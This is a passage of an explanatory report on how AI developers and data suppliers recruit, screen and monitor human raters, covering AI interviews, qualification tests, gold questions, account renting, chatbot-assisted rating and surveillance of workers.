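In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates had already completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw only a candidate's résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw the AI's report. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and hiring managers interviewed the people on it without knowing which group each candidate came from. Of those chosen with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

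The second experiment tested the AI interview in an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applicants. Each method produced 35 finalists, and 19 passed in the group chosen with the AI interview, compared with 12 in the group chosen without it. When Aka and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random, a gap this large appeared about 15% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. It looked stronger after they adjusted for differences between the candidates, and the first experiment also favored the AI interview.

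For anyone hiring raters, the most useful finding is that about 21% of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill on their résumé that the AI then rated "Not Familiar", its lowest grade. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings and was stricter than the AI in every disagreement.

The AI report improved predictions less for experienced candidates. Aka and colleagues used older records to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often the prediction ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, which would happen half the time by chance. Adding the AI report raised the figure from 62% to 79% for junior candidates, but only from 78% to 86% for everyone else, because a longer career already gives recruiters more information. Data companies now want lawyers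 and doctors with long careers, so their gain will probably be closer to the smaller one.

AI interviews may also drive away some of the people that labs and data companies most want. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to micro1's interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, never completed it. In the second experiment, the roughly 6,400 who completed it spent a total of 3,000 to 4,500 hours on it, for 35 places in the final round. Dropouts in that experiment were only slightly more experienced than those who stayed, and applicants' predicted chance of passing made little difference to whether they dropped out. But Aka and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Avery and colleagues, in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview for US technology jobs cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and put off women and the most qualified applicants the most.

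None of these experiments measured how well anyone rates AI answers. A call center saves money when new staff stay for a month, but a rating project may not last that long, and a rater who stays can still have poor judgment. The micro1 study is closer in subject matter, but its measure of success was passing another interview. Explaining how software works is also different from noticing one wrong step in a confidently worded answer after reading dozens of others that day.

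Checking for false claims of expertise is the use of AI interviews most likely to carry over to recruiting raters. A person who lists organic chemistry but can't answer a basic question about it will probably be a poor judge of chemistry answers, and an AI interview can find this out cheaply. There is little evidence that these interviews help choose among people who do know their subject. There is even less when a laboratory wants raters for their opinions or background, since speaking fluently on camera has no obvious bearing on either.

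### Who applies and who stays

Passing the interview does not bring steady work. Dzieza's sources in the industry describe a cycle that starts when a laboratory finds its model weak in, say, chemistry. The laboratory orders data from a supplier, which finds chemists, who work until they have produced a batch. Work then stops while the laboratory tests the data's effect on the model. The laboratory may next ask for only organic chemists, move on to biology, or buy from another supplier. Suppliers often get little notice of these changes, so they keep surplus workers waiting, which costs them almost nothing because the workers are independent contractors.

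This suits people who need money soon and have time to spare. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time workers taking a second job. Futurism reports a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year. Futurism also describes an Ivy League PhD graduate who was relying on food stamps when she applied to Mercor for work at $55 an hour. Unemployment doesn't make people worse judges, and a weak job market has given data companies access to people they could not otherwise have afforded, such as an automotive journalist with more than 20 years in one job.

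The way tasks are assigned after hiring is more likely to harm quality. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks about half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A practicing nurse can't leave a shift to do that. People who are free at short notice get the most work, so their judgments make up more of the data.

Time limits have a similar effect. One retail specialist told Dzieza that her allowance for a difficult task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked chatbots for help, which the software is meant to prevent. Another worker, Chris, stopped the clock while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the limit. His recorded hours made him look faster than he was, which would make the target seem reasonable to whoever set it. Honest, careful workers who took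 the time they needed risked being removed from the project.

Companies often remove raters without giving a reason. On DataAnnotation Tech, the platform Surge AI runs, people may log in and find no tasks. Raters who aren't told what went wrong can't correct it, and those who remain can only guess what the company rewards. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists unclear evaluation, time pressure and inadequate training among the workers' complaints.

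Workers with grievances are more likely to talk to a union or a journalist, so these accounts can't show how common such treatment is. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job and got project work. But she confirmed that a project can pause or end at any time. That uncertainty alone would discourage people who have a steadier option.

Secrecy makes it harder to keep good raters. Workers usually don't know which laboratory they are working for, and if they find out, their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues. Laboratories have legitimate reasons for this. A list of the tasks a laboratory buys would show competitors where its model is weak, and a rater who doesn't know whose chatbot is being tested can't favor it. But secrecy also makes it harder for raters to use their experience to get other work. Someone who has spent a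 year writing excellent rubrics can describe the job only vaguely to the next data company, and may have to start again with another AI interview.

Secrecy also causes trouble when raters are supposed to apply a company's policy. Written instructions never cover every case. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors could ask its researchers about the rest in a shared chat room. On the Instagram project, after Mercor cut the pay, workers lost their help channels and could no longer find a team leader, so they had to make up their own standards for unclear cases.

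White said that many of Prolific's participants, by contrast, have been with the company for years, so it knows how they have performed and has checked their credentials. A laboratory should learn more from such a long record than from a half-hour interview, but White offered no figures comparing the quality of the resulting data.

### What the rules require and companies disclose

China regulates this work directly. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear labeling rules, check samples of the labels for accuracy and train the people who do the labeling. A national standard published in 2025 adds more detailed requirements for training and assessing them. The training required by the 2023 measures is meant to strengthen annotators' respect for the law, and Chinese law restricts what a chatbot may say about politics, so Chinese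 raters partly apply the government's judgment.

The rules may soon matter to American data companies too. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers. Those developers would presumably still have to show that whoever labeled their data had the required training.

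In the United States, the legal disputes have mostly been about pay and employment status. Workers filed three class actions against Mercor within about six months, arguing that the company controls them too closely to classify them as independent contractors. If they win, keeping thousands of people on standby would become more expensive, and companies might hire fewer people and keep them longer. That could improve both the data and the jobs, but companies would also find it harder to bring in a rare specialist for a few hours.

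Outsiders depend mainly on what a lab discloses to learn how it chooses its raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

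Three of the questions in Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* concern data made by people. They cover the five largest sources of such data, the instructions given to the workers, and the workers' pay, location and labor protections. All three belong to a group on how companies acquire data, in which companies tend to score poorly, according to the project's website.

A laboratory could score perfectly on these three questions without disclosing much of what matters for oversight, including what qualifications the workers had, whether they passed a test, and how many the company rejected or later removed. It could name Mercor as its supplier, publish its instructions and report paying $60 an hour in Ohio, and readers would still not know whether the people judging its medical answers had studied medicine.

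## Do qualification tests pick better raters?

A medical degree shows that someone has studied medicine, but not that they can spot a subtle mistake in a chatbot's medical advice. Laboratories and data companies therefore often give applicants a qualification test, which is a sample of the work marked against reference answers. The evidence suggests that these tests are good at keeping out people who guess or don't read the instructions, but it is much less certain that the people who pass are more often right.

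### How a test works

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test for choosing raters to help train a model that predicts which of two images people would prefer for a given prompt. The researchers first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Each applicant then judged 20 of those pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists on at least 16.

Test questions should resemble the work. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, needed undergraduates who could tell whether a science or mathematics question made sense. It tested candidates on a mix of five sound questions and five with factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. It also helps if the right answers are beyond dispute. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend both properties for the known-answer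 questions that companies use to monitor raters at work, and the same reasoning applies to entry tests. But anyone who reads carefully would pass a test made up only of obvious questions, so it couldn't identify the people with the best judgment.

The image test had the opposite problem, because the artists reached only 80% agreement. If that means a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of the pairs, that artist would score 16 out of 20 on average, which is the pass mark. The artist would then have a 37% chance of failing. Ma and colleagues asked raters who passed to consider beauty, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. They set no fixed standard because preferences are subjective, but the test had already imposed one by rejecting applicants whose taste differed too much from the artists'.

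Reference answers can also be plainly wrong. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens gave ordinary members of Prolific 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a widely used reading-comprehension dataset. They checked by hand 50 questions on which the raters' answers did not fully match the official one. The official answer was correct in only 12, and in eight the raters were right and the official answer was wrong. These were disputed questions, so the error rate across the whole dataset must be much lower, but a test that included them would penalize some careful applicants for correct answers.

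### What a pass mark lets through

Even with perfect reference answers, luck matters in a short test. If raters must choose correctly between two images at least 16 times out of 20, someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing. But a middling rater, who is right 70% of the time, has a 24% chance. The chance is 63% for someone who is right 80% of the time and 96% for a strong rater who is right 90% of the time.

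The rater pool also depends on who applies. Suppose 20% of applicants are strong, 50% are middling and 30% guess. About 31% of applicants will pass. Of those who pass, about 61% will be strong and nearly all the rest will be middling.

Retakes make this worse. With three attempts, each using fresh questions, a middling rater's chance of passing rises from 24% to 56%. Strong raters gain little because almost all of them pass the first time. The table compares retakes with two ways of making the test harder to pass by luck.

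| Applicant | 16 of 20, one attempt | 16 of 20, three attempts | 18 of 20, one attempt | 80 of 100, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser (right 50% of the time) | 0.6% | 2% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| Middling (70%) | 24% | 56% | 4% | 2% |
| Strong (90%) | 96% | Over 99% | 68% | Over 99% |
| **Share of those passing who are strong** | **61%** | **41%** | **88%** | **96%** |

Raising the pass mark to 18 gives a better pool, but a third of the strong applicants fail. A longer test removes more of the middling raters and keeps nearly all the strong ones, but everyone has to answer five times as many questions.

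Real tests vary widely in length and pass mark. Each *SafeTutors* test had ten questions, and undergraduates had to classify at least eight correctly. A guesser would pass about 5% of the time and a middling rater 38%. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models notice early signs of danger in videos, was much stricter with its raters. Its qualification test used 50 videos and required more than 98% agreement with experts on the categories. If each video had one category, a single mistake would mean failure, and someone who is right 98% of the time would have a 36% chance of passing. Seven people made it into the final group. That may be enough for a benchmark, but a company that needs thousands of raters could not be so strict.

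Companies can also set several tests in a row, as Meta did for Llama 2, the language model it released in 2023. According to the appendix of *Llama 2* (2023), applicants began with a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They had to score 90% on the first part to continue, and average 4 on the other two to pass.

The second test had 42 questions, which covered sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two answers. To pass, applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. In the third test, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, they chose at least six of 18 prompts and wrote responses. Meta's staff marked these by hand, and the average mark had to be above 4.

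Someone who agreed with Meta's team 75% of the time, the cutoff OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, would have had about an 8% chance of passing the third test.

A series of tests separates strong applicants from weak ones better than a single test does. If the results are independent, an applicant with a 90% chance of passing each of four tests has a 66% chance of passing them all, while one with a 50% chance on each has a 6% chance. But about a third of the stronger applicants still fail. Meta's writing tests may also have excluded people who judge answers well but write awkwardly, which matters if the company mainly needs raters to compare answers.

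### Does passing predict good work?

This arithmetic holds only if strong applicants become strong raters. People may try harder on a test than on the job, or lose interest after a few weeks.

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* that the quality of people's work changes surprisingly little, at least when the work is simple. They studied Mechanical Turk workers who wrote questions and answers about pictures. Each worker's accuracy on the first five tasks, about 70 question-answer pairs, predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points.

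Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment in which workers checked statements about pictures, such as whether some zebras had stripes. They randomly assigned each worker a minimum accuracy of either 70% or 96% on questions with known answers. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but of the 267 people who could see that they had to reach 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. This is a good argument for testing people at the start, because a company evidently can't rely on a strict standard to make weak raters improve.

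The predictions covered only people who completed at least 200 tasks, so they left out anyone who gave up early. An answer also counted as accurate if most of the other workers who checked it accepted it. This works well for pictures. When the researchers checked 1,000 items themselves, they agreed with the majority on 98% of them. A majority of crowd raters would be a much less reliable guide to whether a chatbot has given sound legal advice.

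The most informative study of a harder task is *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), which recruited Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries of articles. The researchers tested 200 people in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, each person read three articles, each with one summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, such as whether it was faithful to the article. The researchers checked the answers against their own ratings and allowed applicants at most one mistake.

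The last article came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Despite their excellent records, 62 of the 200 raters failed this check. Only 26 passed the whole test. Zhang and colleagues then gave those 26 about an hour of further rating to see who would keep going, and 12 finished.

The researchers next gave these 12 a different task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight completed it, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534. Another 276 people, who met the same requirements for past work but had not taken the tests, reached only 0.080. Zhang and colleagues then removed anyone in the second group who had worked too fast to read the text or had done fewer than three tasks, but agreement hardly changed. Screening had clearly found people who gave more consistent answers, although some of the difference may be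 due to the hour of extra work rather than the test.

A stricter test can exclude many more applicants for little or no benefit. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which describes a collection of recordings in which raters identify the speaker's emotion, reports results for several versions of its entry test. In one version, only 23.5% of applicants passed. In the final version, which left out some extra comparison questions, 55.9% passed, agreement rose modestly to 41.3% and accuracy fell slightly to 59.2%.

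Sometimes a company can get good results with hardly any screening by asking several people to rate each item. Pei and Jurgens asked a sample of Prolific members, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, to rate how offensive online comments were. Individual raters agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.29, but the averages of about nine ratings per comment correlated at 0.67 with the scores in an existing dataset. However, averaging doesn't correct errors that most raters share, and neither does a test that selects people for agreeing with one another.

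### Consistent raters can be wrong

Researchers call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Agreement among raters is evidence only of reliability, though companies often treat it as evidence of validity too.

Zhang and colleagues compared their screened workers with experts on 50 questions from the final task. The correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.03, where 1 means they ranked the summaries in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. This gives no sign that screening found accurate raters, but the plausible range, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to establish that screening failed.

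In one of these questions, the original summary said that gadgets that track sleep and heart rate might help people live longer. The second summary was a garbled sentence that mentioned smartphones three times. Both groups rated how much of the second summary's information also appeared in the first. The experts' typical score was 1 out of 5, meaning almost none, while the screened workers' was 3.

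The screened workers may have shared a generous reading of the scale, which would raise their agreement with one another and lower their agreement with the experts. The entry test could not have detected this because it covered other qualities of a summary. The experts were also an imperfect standard, since their alpha was 0.52, about the same as the screened workers'.

Recent studies still tend to check agreement more carefully than correctness. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer entry test than Zhang and colleagues did. Applicants on Prolific read 20 documents, each with six summaries, and scored every summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Their scores had to correlate with an expert's at 0.65 or higher on all four criteria. About one in five applicants passed (167 of 787).

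In the main study, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, far above what Zhang and colleagues had achieved. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the test, because the researchers also excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the other raters', which raises agreement by itself. Their checks during the study compared raters with one another, not with the experts on new documents. Each subject also had only one expert, so the test may partly have selected people who shared that expert's taste.

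The choice of measure also matters, because a rater who scored every summary one point lower than the expert did would still correlate perfectly with the expert. The lower scores do no harm if a company only wants to know which summary is better, but they do if it uses the scores to decide whether an answer is good enough to show users.

Ma and colleagues report a similar improvement for image preferences. Their raters agreed 76.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% in an earlier dataset. But the new dataset included high-quality photographs and images from newer models, and it is easy to choose between a good photograph and a poor generated image. To show that the test caused the improvement, the researchers would have had to give the same images to people who had failed it.

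Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic problem that raters may judge how harmful an answer is without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot, as people often do in surveys. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

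Screening can have a large effect on what a model learns. Removing the inconsistent raters probably improved the verdicts if those raters were careless, but if they were torn between two reasonable views, the company removed people who had noticed a real difficulty. Because an entry test has one correct answer per question, it can't distinguish careless applicants from torn ones, and it favors applicants who are sure of themselves.

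A company could find out fairly easily whether its own test picks better raters. It could admit a small random group of applicants who failed, have experts check a sample of everyone's work without knowing who had passed, and compare the two groups. The test would be worth keeping if those who passed were clearly more accurate. The main drawbacks are the time experts would spend and some poor ratings, which the company could leave out of training.

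### Leaked answers and help from AI

A test also loses its value if applicants don't answer for themselves. Crowd workers trade advice on forums, so a company that gives everyone the same 20 questions should expect the answers to circulate. A large pool of questions makes copying harder. On average, two people who took Ma and colleagues' test would have had less than one pair of images in common. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different check questions for their experiment so that nobody could memorize them.

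A large pool of questions is little protection against applicants who use chatbots, which can answer questions that no applicant has seen. Zhang and colleagues also ran several AI models on their 50 questions, and the scores from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts'. An applicant who copied GPT-4 would have looked far more expert than the people who did the work honestly.

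When a test measures whether people can catch an AI's errors, someone who passes with a chatbot's help hasn't shown that they can, even if their answers are good. They will probably use the chatbot on the job as well. The company would then be paying human rates for AI judgments, and any mistake the chatbot shares with the model in training would go unnoticed.

Companies can defend themselves by watching applicants by webcam, as micro1 does in its interviews, or by asking them to explain a few of their answers in a live conversation. They can also keep testing people after they start. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset whose raters began with a training phase. About one in eleven tasks in that phase was an attention test, and anyone who failed two was removed. Over the whole project, the organizers removed more than 350 people who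 had failed several checks. They also treated suspected AI-written responses as grounds for removal, though some of these suspicions may be wrong because a fluent writer can be mistaken for a chatbot.

### Who can afford to take the test

Tests also affect who applies. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) points out that applicants who fail the screening questions at the start of a job have worked for nothing. If a test takes 50 minutes and one applicant in five passes, applicants do more than four hours of unpaid work for each one who passes. Like a long AI interview, an unpaid test may discourage some of the people it was meant to find from applying.

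Kummerfeld's main concern is a less visible entry requirement. Many of the better-paid tasks on Mechanical Turk are open only to workers who have had a certain number of tasks approved, and 5,000 is a common threshold. From workers' accounts on Reddit, Kummerfeld estimated that reaching it takes a median of 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week, mostly on tasks that pay badly. The median wage on the whole platform was $2.54 an hour.

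To see whether this experience was worth requiring, Kummerfeld gave two tasks to 15 groups of about 15 people. The groups differed in how many tasks their members had completed and what percentage had been approved. In the harder task, people had to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a short document. Fewer than a quarter of those with an approval rate below 99% did well. Among those above 99%, people with more experience did better. In the easier task, judging whether sentences were positive or negative, people with high approval rates again did better, but those with more experience did not consistently do better.

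These groups were small, and people could decide whether to finish. In the harder task, 657 people opened the document and left, while 216 completed it. Kummerfeld concluded that companies could halve the usual threshold to 2,500 tasks without much loss of quality, and perhaps go lower for some tasks. The 276 unscreened workers in Zhang and colleagues' study also showed that a good record is a weak substitute for a test when the work is difficult. Some researchers now require both a good record and a test. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) required 500 approved tasks, a 90% approval rate and a pass in an English test that closely resembled the work.

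Paying people to take a test is one remedy, and it can be cheap. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark about social norms in everyday physical situations, paid each of 350 applicants $1 for a screening task. About a third passed, so the payments came to roughly $3 per person accepted.

Zhang and colleagues also paid $1, but this was not fair pay because it worked out at about $2 an hour. Their whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 people they found. Paying $12 an hour for the test would have added about $1,000, which would matter to a university team but very little to a laboratory that spends millions on data.

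Kummerfeld prefers a paid trial, in which a company opens a short piece of real work to a broad group, pays everyone who does it, and invites back those who do it well. Hata and colleagues' results suggest that even five tasks might be enough if the work is simple and someone can check the answers. Newcomers wouldn't need months of badly paid work to qualify, and the company could keep whatever good data the trial produced.

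## How are careless or dishonest raters caught once at work?

Companies keep checking raters after hiring them, because someone who worked carefully during a paid trial may later get tired or bored, or rent the account to a stranger. Checks on the ratings are fairly good at finding people who don't pay attention. It is harder to find raters who are attentive but wrong, and harder still to establish who did the work, or whether a person did it at all.

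### Why preferences are hard to check

Sensible raters might disagree about whether a grieving user needs warmth or practical advice, so a single choice can't show whether a rater read the replies.

Nobody can trace a bad model to one rater. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that training mixes many people's ratings and that developers then judge the model on dozens of measures. Yet careless ratings add up, and Liu and colleagues cite research that found error rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

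The usual method is to have an expert, such as a senior rater, judge a sample of the same items and count the matches. To work out how much this reveals, Liu and colleagues imagine a rater who gives an item proper attention with probability t and otherwise picks an answer at random.

Suppose attentive people choose answer A 90% of the time. An attentive rater and an expert will both choose A on 81% of such items and both choose B on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A random pick matches the expert half the time, so a rater who attends to only half the items will match on 66%. If p is the probability that an attentive person chooses A, and the expert chooses in the same way, the formula is:

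probability of matching the expert = 1/2 + 2t(p − 1/2)²

The check can make a careless rater look better than an attentive one if the expert's tastes differ from the raters'. For example, if the expert chooses A only 10% of the time, a fully attentive rater will match the expert on 18% of items and a half-attentive one on 34%.

A self-consistency check avoids this problem by showing a rater some items twice and comparing the two answers. Suppose the rater doesn't remember the first answer and makes each choice independently, with the same probabilities as before. The match is then better than chance only if the rater pays attention both times, which happens with probability t²:

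probability of matching oneself = 1/2 + 2t²(p − 1/2)²

When a rater's attention falls by half, self-consistency drops from 82% to 58%, a larger drop than in agreement with the expert. A company that accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake would need about 36 repeated items to tell the two raters apart, compared with about 78 items judged by an expert.

This version follows from the rater model of Liu and colleagues if repeats are independent. They instead assume that a careful rater has a fairly settled preference and attends to a repeated item either both times or neither time. If careful raters never changed their minds, full attention would produce 100% self-consistency and half attention 75%, and 11 repeated items would be enough.

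The difference between these assumptions matters most when the two answers are close in quality:

| Check | Match at full and half attention, 90–10 items | Match at full and half attention, 60–40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Against an expert | 82%, 66% | 52%, 51% |
| Against oneself, if each choice is independent | 82%, 58% | 52%, 50.5% |
| Against oneself, if preferences are settled | 100%, 75% | 100%, 75% |

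A 60–40 split could mean that everyone wavers, or that 60% of people firmly prefer one answer and 40% firmly prefer the other. If everyone wavers, neither check is much use. If people have firm but different views, the self-consistency check works well, but an expert would have to judge roughly 27,000 items to tell the two raters apart. Real raters probably fall in between.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many items an expert would need to check in four public datasets, using AI preference models as a stand-in for the true probabilities. Even under ideal conditions, the expert would need to check between 100 and 500 items per rater in three of the datasets. The fourth required far fewer because the better answer was usually obvious. If a rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company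 that could afford this could hire the experts as raters instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

Their case for self-consistency is still mostly theoretical, because they tried several values for how often careful raters contradict themselves instead of measuring it. A rater who recognizes a repeated item can copy the earlier answer. A longer gap between repeats makes this less likely, but if the laboratory has changed its instructions in the meantime, a conscientious rater should change some answers too. On questions of value, a careful rater may also give two different answers because they are torn.

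The biggest weakness of repeated items is that they miss raters who are consistently wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer will score 100%, and so may one who misunderstood the instructions on the first day. An expert could catch both, so a company would do better to use repeated items to check all its raters for inattention and save its experts' time for finding consistent mistakes.

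### Gold questions and bonuses

An expert can settle the answer to a gold question once, and the company can then use it to check thousands of raters. The company can also base raters' pay on how they do on these questions. Liu and colleagues study a simple contract that gives everyone base pay and adds a bonus for those who pass.

Raters adjust their effort to the test, so a company can't get exactly the effort it wants just by adding gold questions. When the test is long enough to measure effort accurately, anyone comfortably above the pass mark is almost certain to receive the bonus. Extra care then earns them nothing, so they can relax until they are only just above it.

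As a result, more questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu and colleagues measure how far the company's outcome falls short of what it could achieve if it observed effort directly. With a pass mark and n gold questions, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by about 58%. If pay instead rises steadily with the rater's average score, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same increase cuts it by 75%. But a pass mark gives the company a better idea of how much effort raters will settle on. All of this assumes that raters weigh effort against money quite precisely, which few people do.

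Gold questions, like entry tests, work better when they have clear answers and resemble real work. A careful rater and a guesser look the same on a question that divides people evenly, and raters who can spot the gold questions can be careful only on those. To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to pick the pairs whose preferred answer it predicts with the most confidence, then having experts remove the bad ones. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

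In a test of the idea on Prolific, 90 people each compared nine pairs of answers and picked the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 raters, the checks were gold questions. In one, a user wanted to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and one answer advised against it while the other offered suggestions. The other 45 raters saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer, which is a common attention check in surveys.

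| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of check separated better raters from worse ones. The gap was 11 points with real gold questions and 7 with added instructions, but with only 45 people in each group and seven items per person, that difference could easily be chance. The added instructions were also a strange test of judgment. To pass the question about the ex, raters had to follow an added instruction to select the answer with the hurtful suggestions. Someone who compared the answers carefully but skimmed that instruction would have failed.

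The researchers had chosen the other seven items for their clear answers too, so the experiment suggests that people who get one easy item wrong are more likely to get others wrong, but not that those who pass are good at hard ones. It also can't show whether bonuses make people more careful, since everyone could earn one. Two questions are too few to decide anyone's pay, because a rater who is right 95% of the time would miss at least one, and lose the bonus, about 10% of the time.

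### Rented and false accounts

These checks apply to an account, and the person using it may not be the one who passed the entry test. Outlier pays people at rates customary in their country, so an account registered in Canada is worth much more than one registered in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that exploits this difference. People sell accounts outright, or rent them to someone in a poorer country and split the pay. The reporters found offers of accounts at several companies, including Prolific. One man in Kenya told them that he used a Canadian's account and was allowed to keep half the money.

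The size of the market for rater accounts is uncertain. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members, a dealer boasted of opening ten accounts a day, and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. Dealers have reason to exaggerate, and some have nothing to sell. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived. *AI training is booming*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering accounts, about 40 of which Meta had removed. It also mentions internal records showing that Scale AI had fought such fraud and restricted users from some countries. The trade is widespread, but these figures don't measure what share of ratings comes from false accounts.

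Expert projects are affected too. One man offered AlgorithmWatch's reporters a team that could work on mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts, and another said he could handle mathematics, chemistry, biology "and more". A laboratory might believe that a chemist is judging its chemistry answers when the chemist only passed the test. But a person who rents an account isn't necessarily less able than its owner. One worker in Nairobi, for example, gave his specialty as mathematical problem-solving and may have been excellent at it.

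The harm this does depends on what the laboratory wants from its raters. If the task has correct answers, experts can still check the work, whoever did it. But if the laboratory wants to know what Canadians find offensive, a Kenyan using a Canadian account spoils the result, and no test of accuracy or consistency will reveal it.

If one person controls three accounts and gives the same answers on each, a majority verdict among them loses its advantage over a single rater. The accounts would also agree with each other 100% of the time, so the company might think they were its best raters.

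AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said everyone must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. One Outlier worker in Germany had noticed the company banning many more people. Stricter enforcement probably helps, but people will have a reason to get around it as long as the same task pays several times more in one country than in another.

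### AI-written work

A rater can also hand the work to a chatbot. Mercor has caught contractors doing this, and the retail specialist whose time limit kept shrinking admitted to it. Neither account shows how common it is.

The checks described so far are poorly suited to catching raters who use chatbots. A good gold question has an obvious answer, which a chatbot will usually get right. Chatbots can also be very consistent, as Banerjee and colleagues found with their labelling model. A rater who pastes everything into a chatbot could therefore outscore a tired but honest rater. If the company gives more work to the raters with the best scores, it will end up buying even more AI judgments.

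Laboratories use human ratings to find out where AI judges go wrong, and ratings that come from AI make this check unreliable, which is a bigger problem than the wasted money. Suppose an AI judge agrees with unassisted raters 70% of the time and with chatbot-assisted raters 90% of the time. If a fifth of the ratings come from assisted raters, the laboratory will measure 74% agreement and think its judge is better than it is.

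The damage may be greater when experts use AI to write rubrics, since *RubricBench* found AI-written rubrics far less reliable on difficult pairs. A laboratory that pays for a specialist's rubric and gets a chatbot's doesn't get the knowledge it paid for. Using AI to correct grammar or find a source does much less harm, so a company needs to tell raters which uses it allows. It should also give them enough time to do the work themselves.

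### Identity checks and surveillance

Many data companies try to solve these problems by watching people more closely. An identity check when someone joins is reasonable because it makes false accounts harder to open, and a later check can help show whether the same person is still using the account. Software that records activity is harder to justify, especially for preference comparisons, because a rater who stops to think can look idle, as with Mercor's tracking program.

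In October 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, each on behalf of an Outlier worker. The group's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, puts the number of people on the platform at more than 900,000. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) lists three grievances: tracking tools on workers' devices, repeated face scans, and workers' unanswered requests for their own data.

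*Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes a report by Reuters, which saw the complaints. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that supported the complaints, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and video of their faces to Persona, a verification company.

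Scale AI told The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports researchers' accusation that the platform passes data to third parties without consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Even if workers agreed, they may not have had much choice if refusing meant losing the work.

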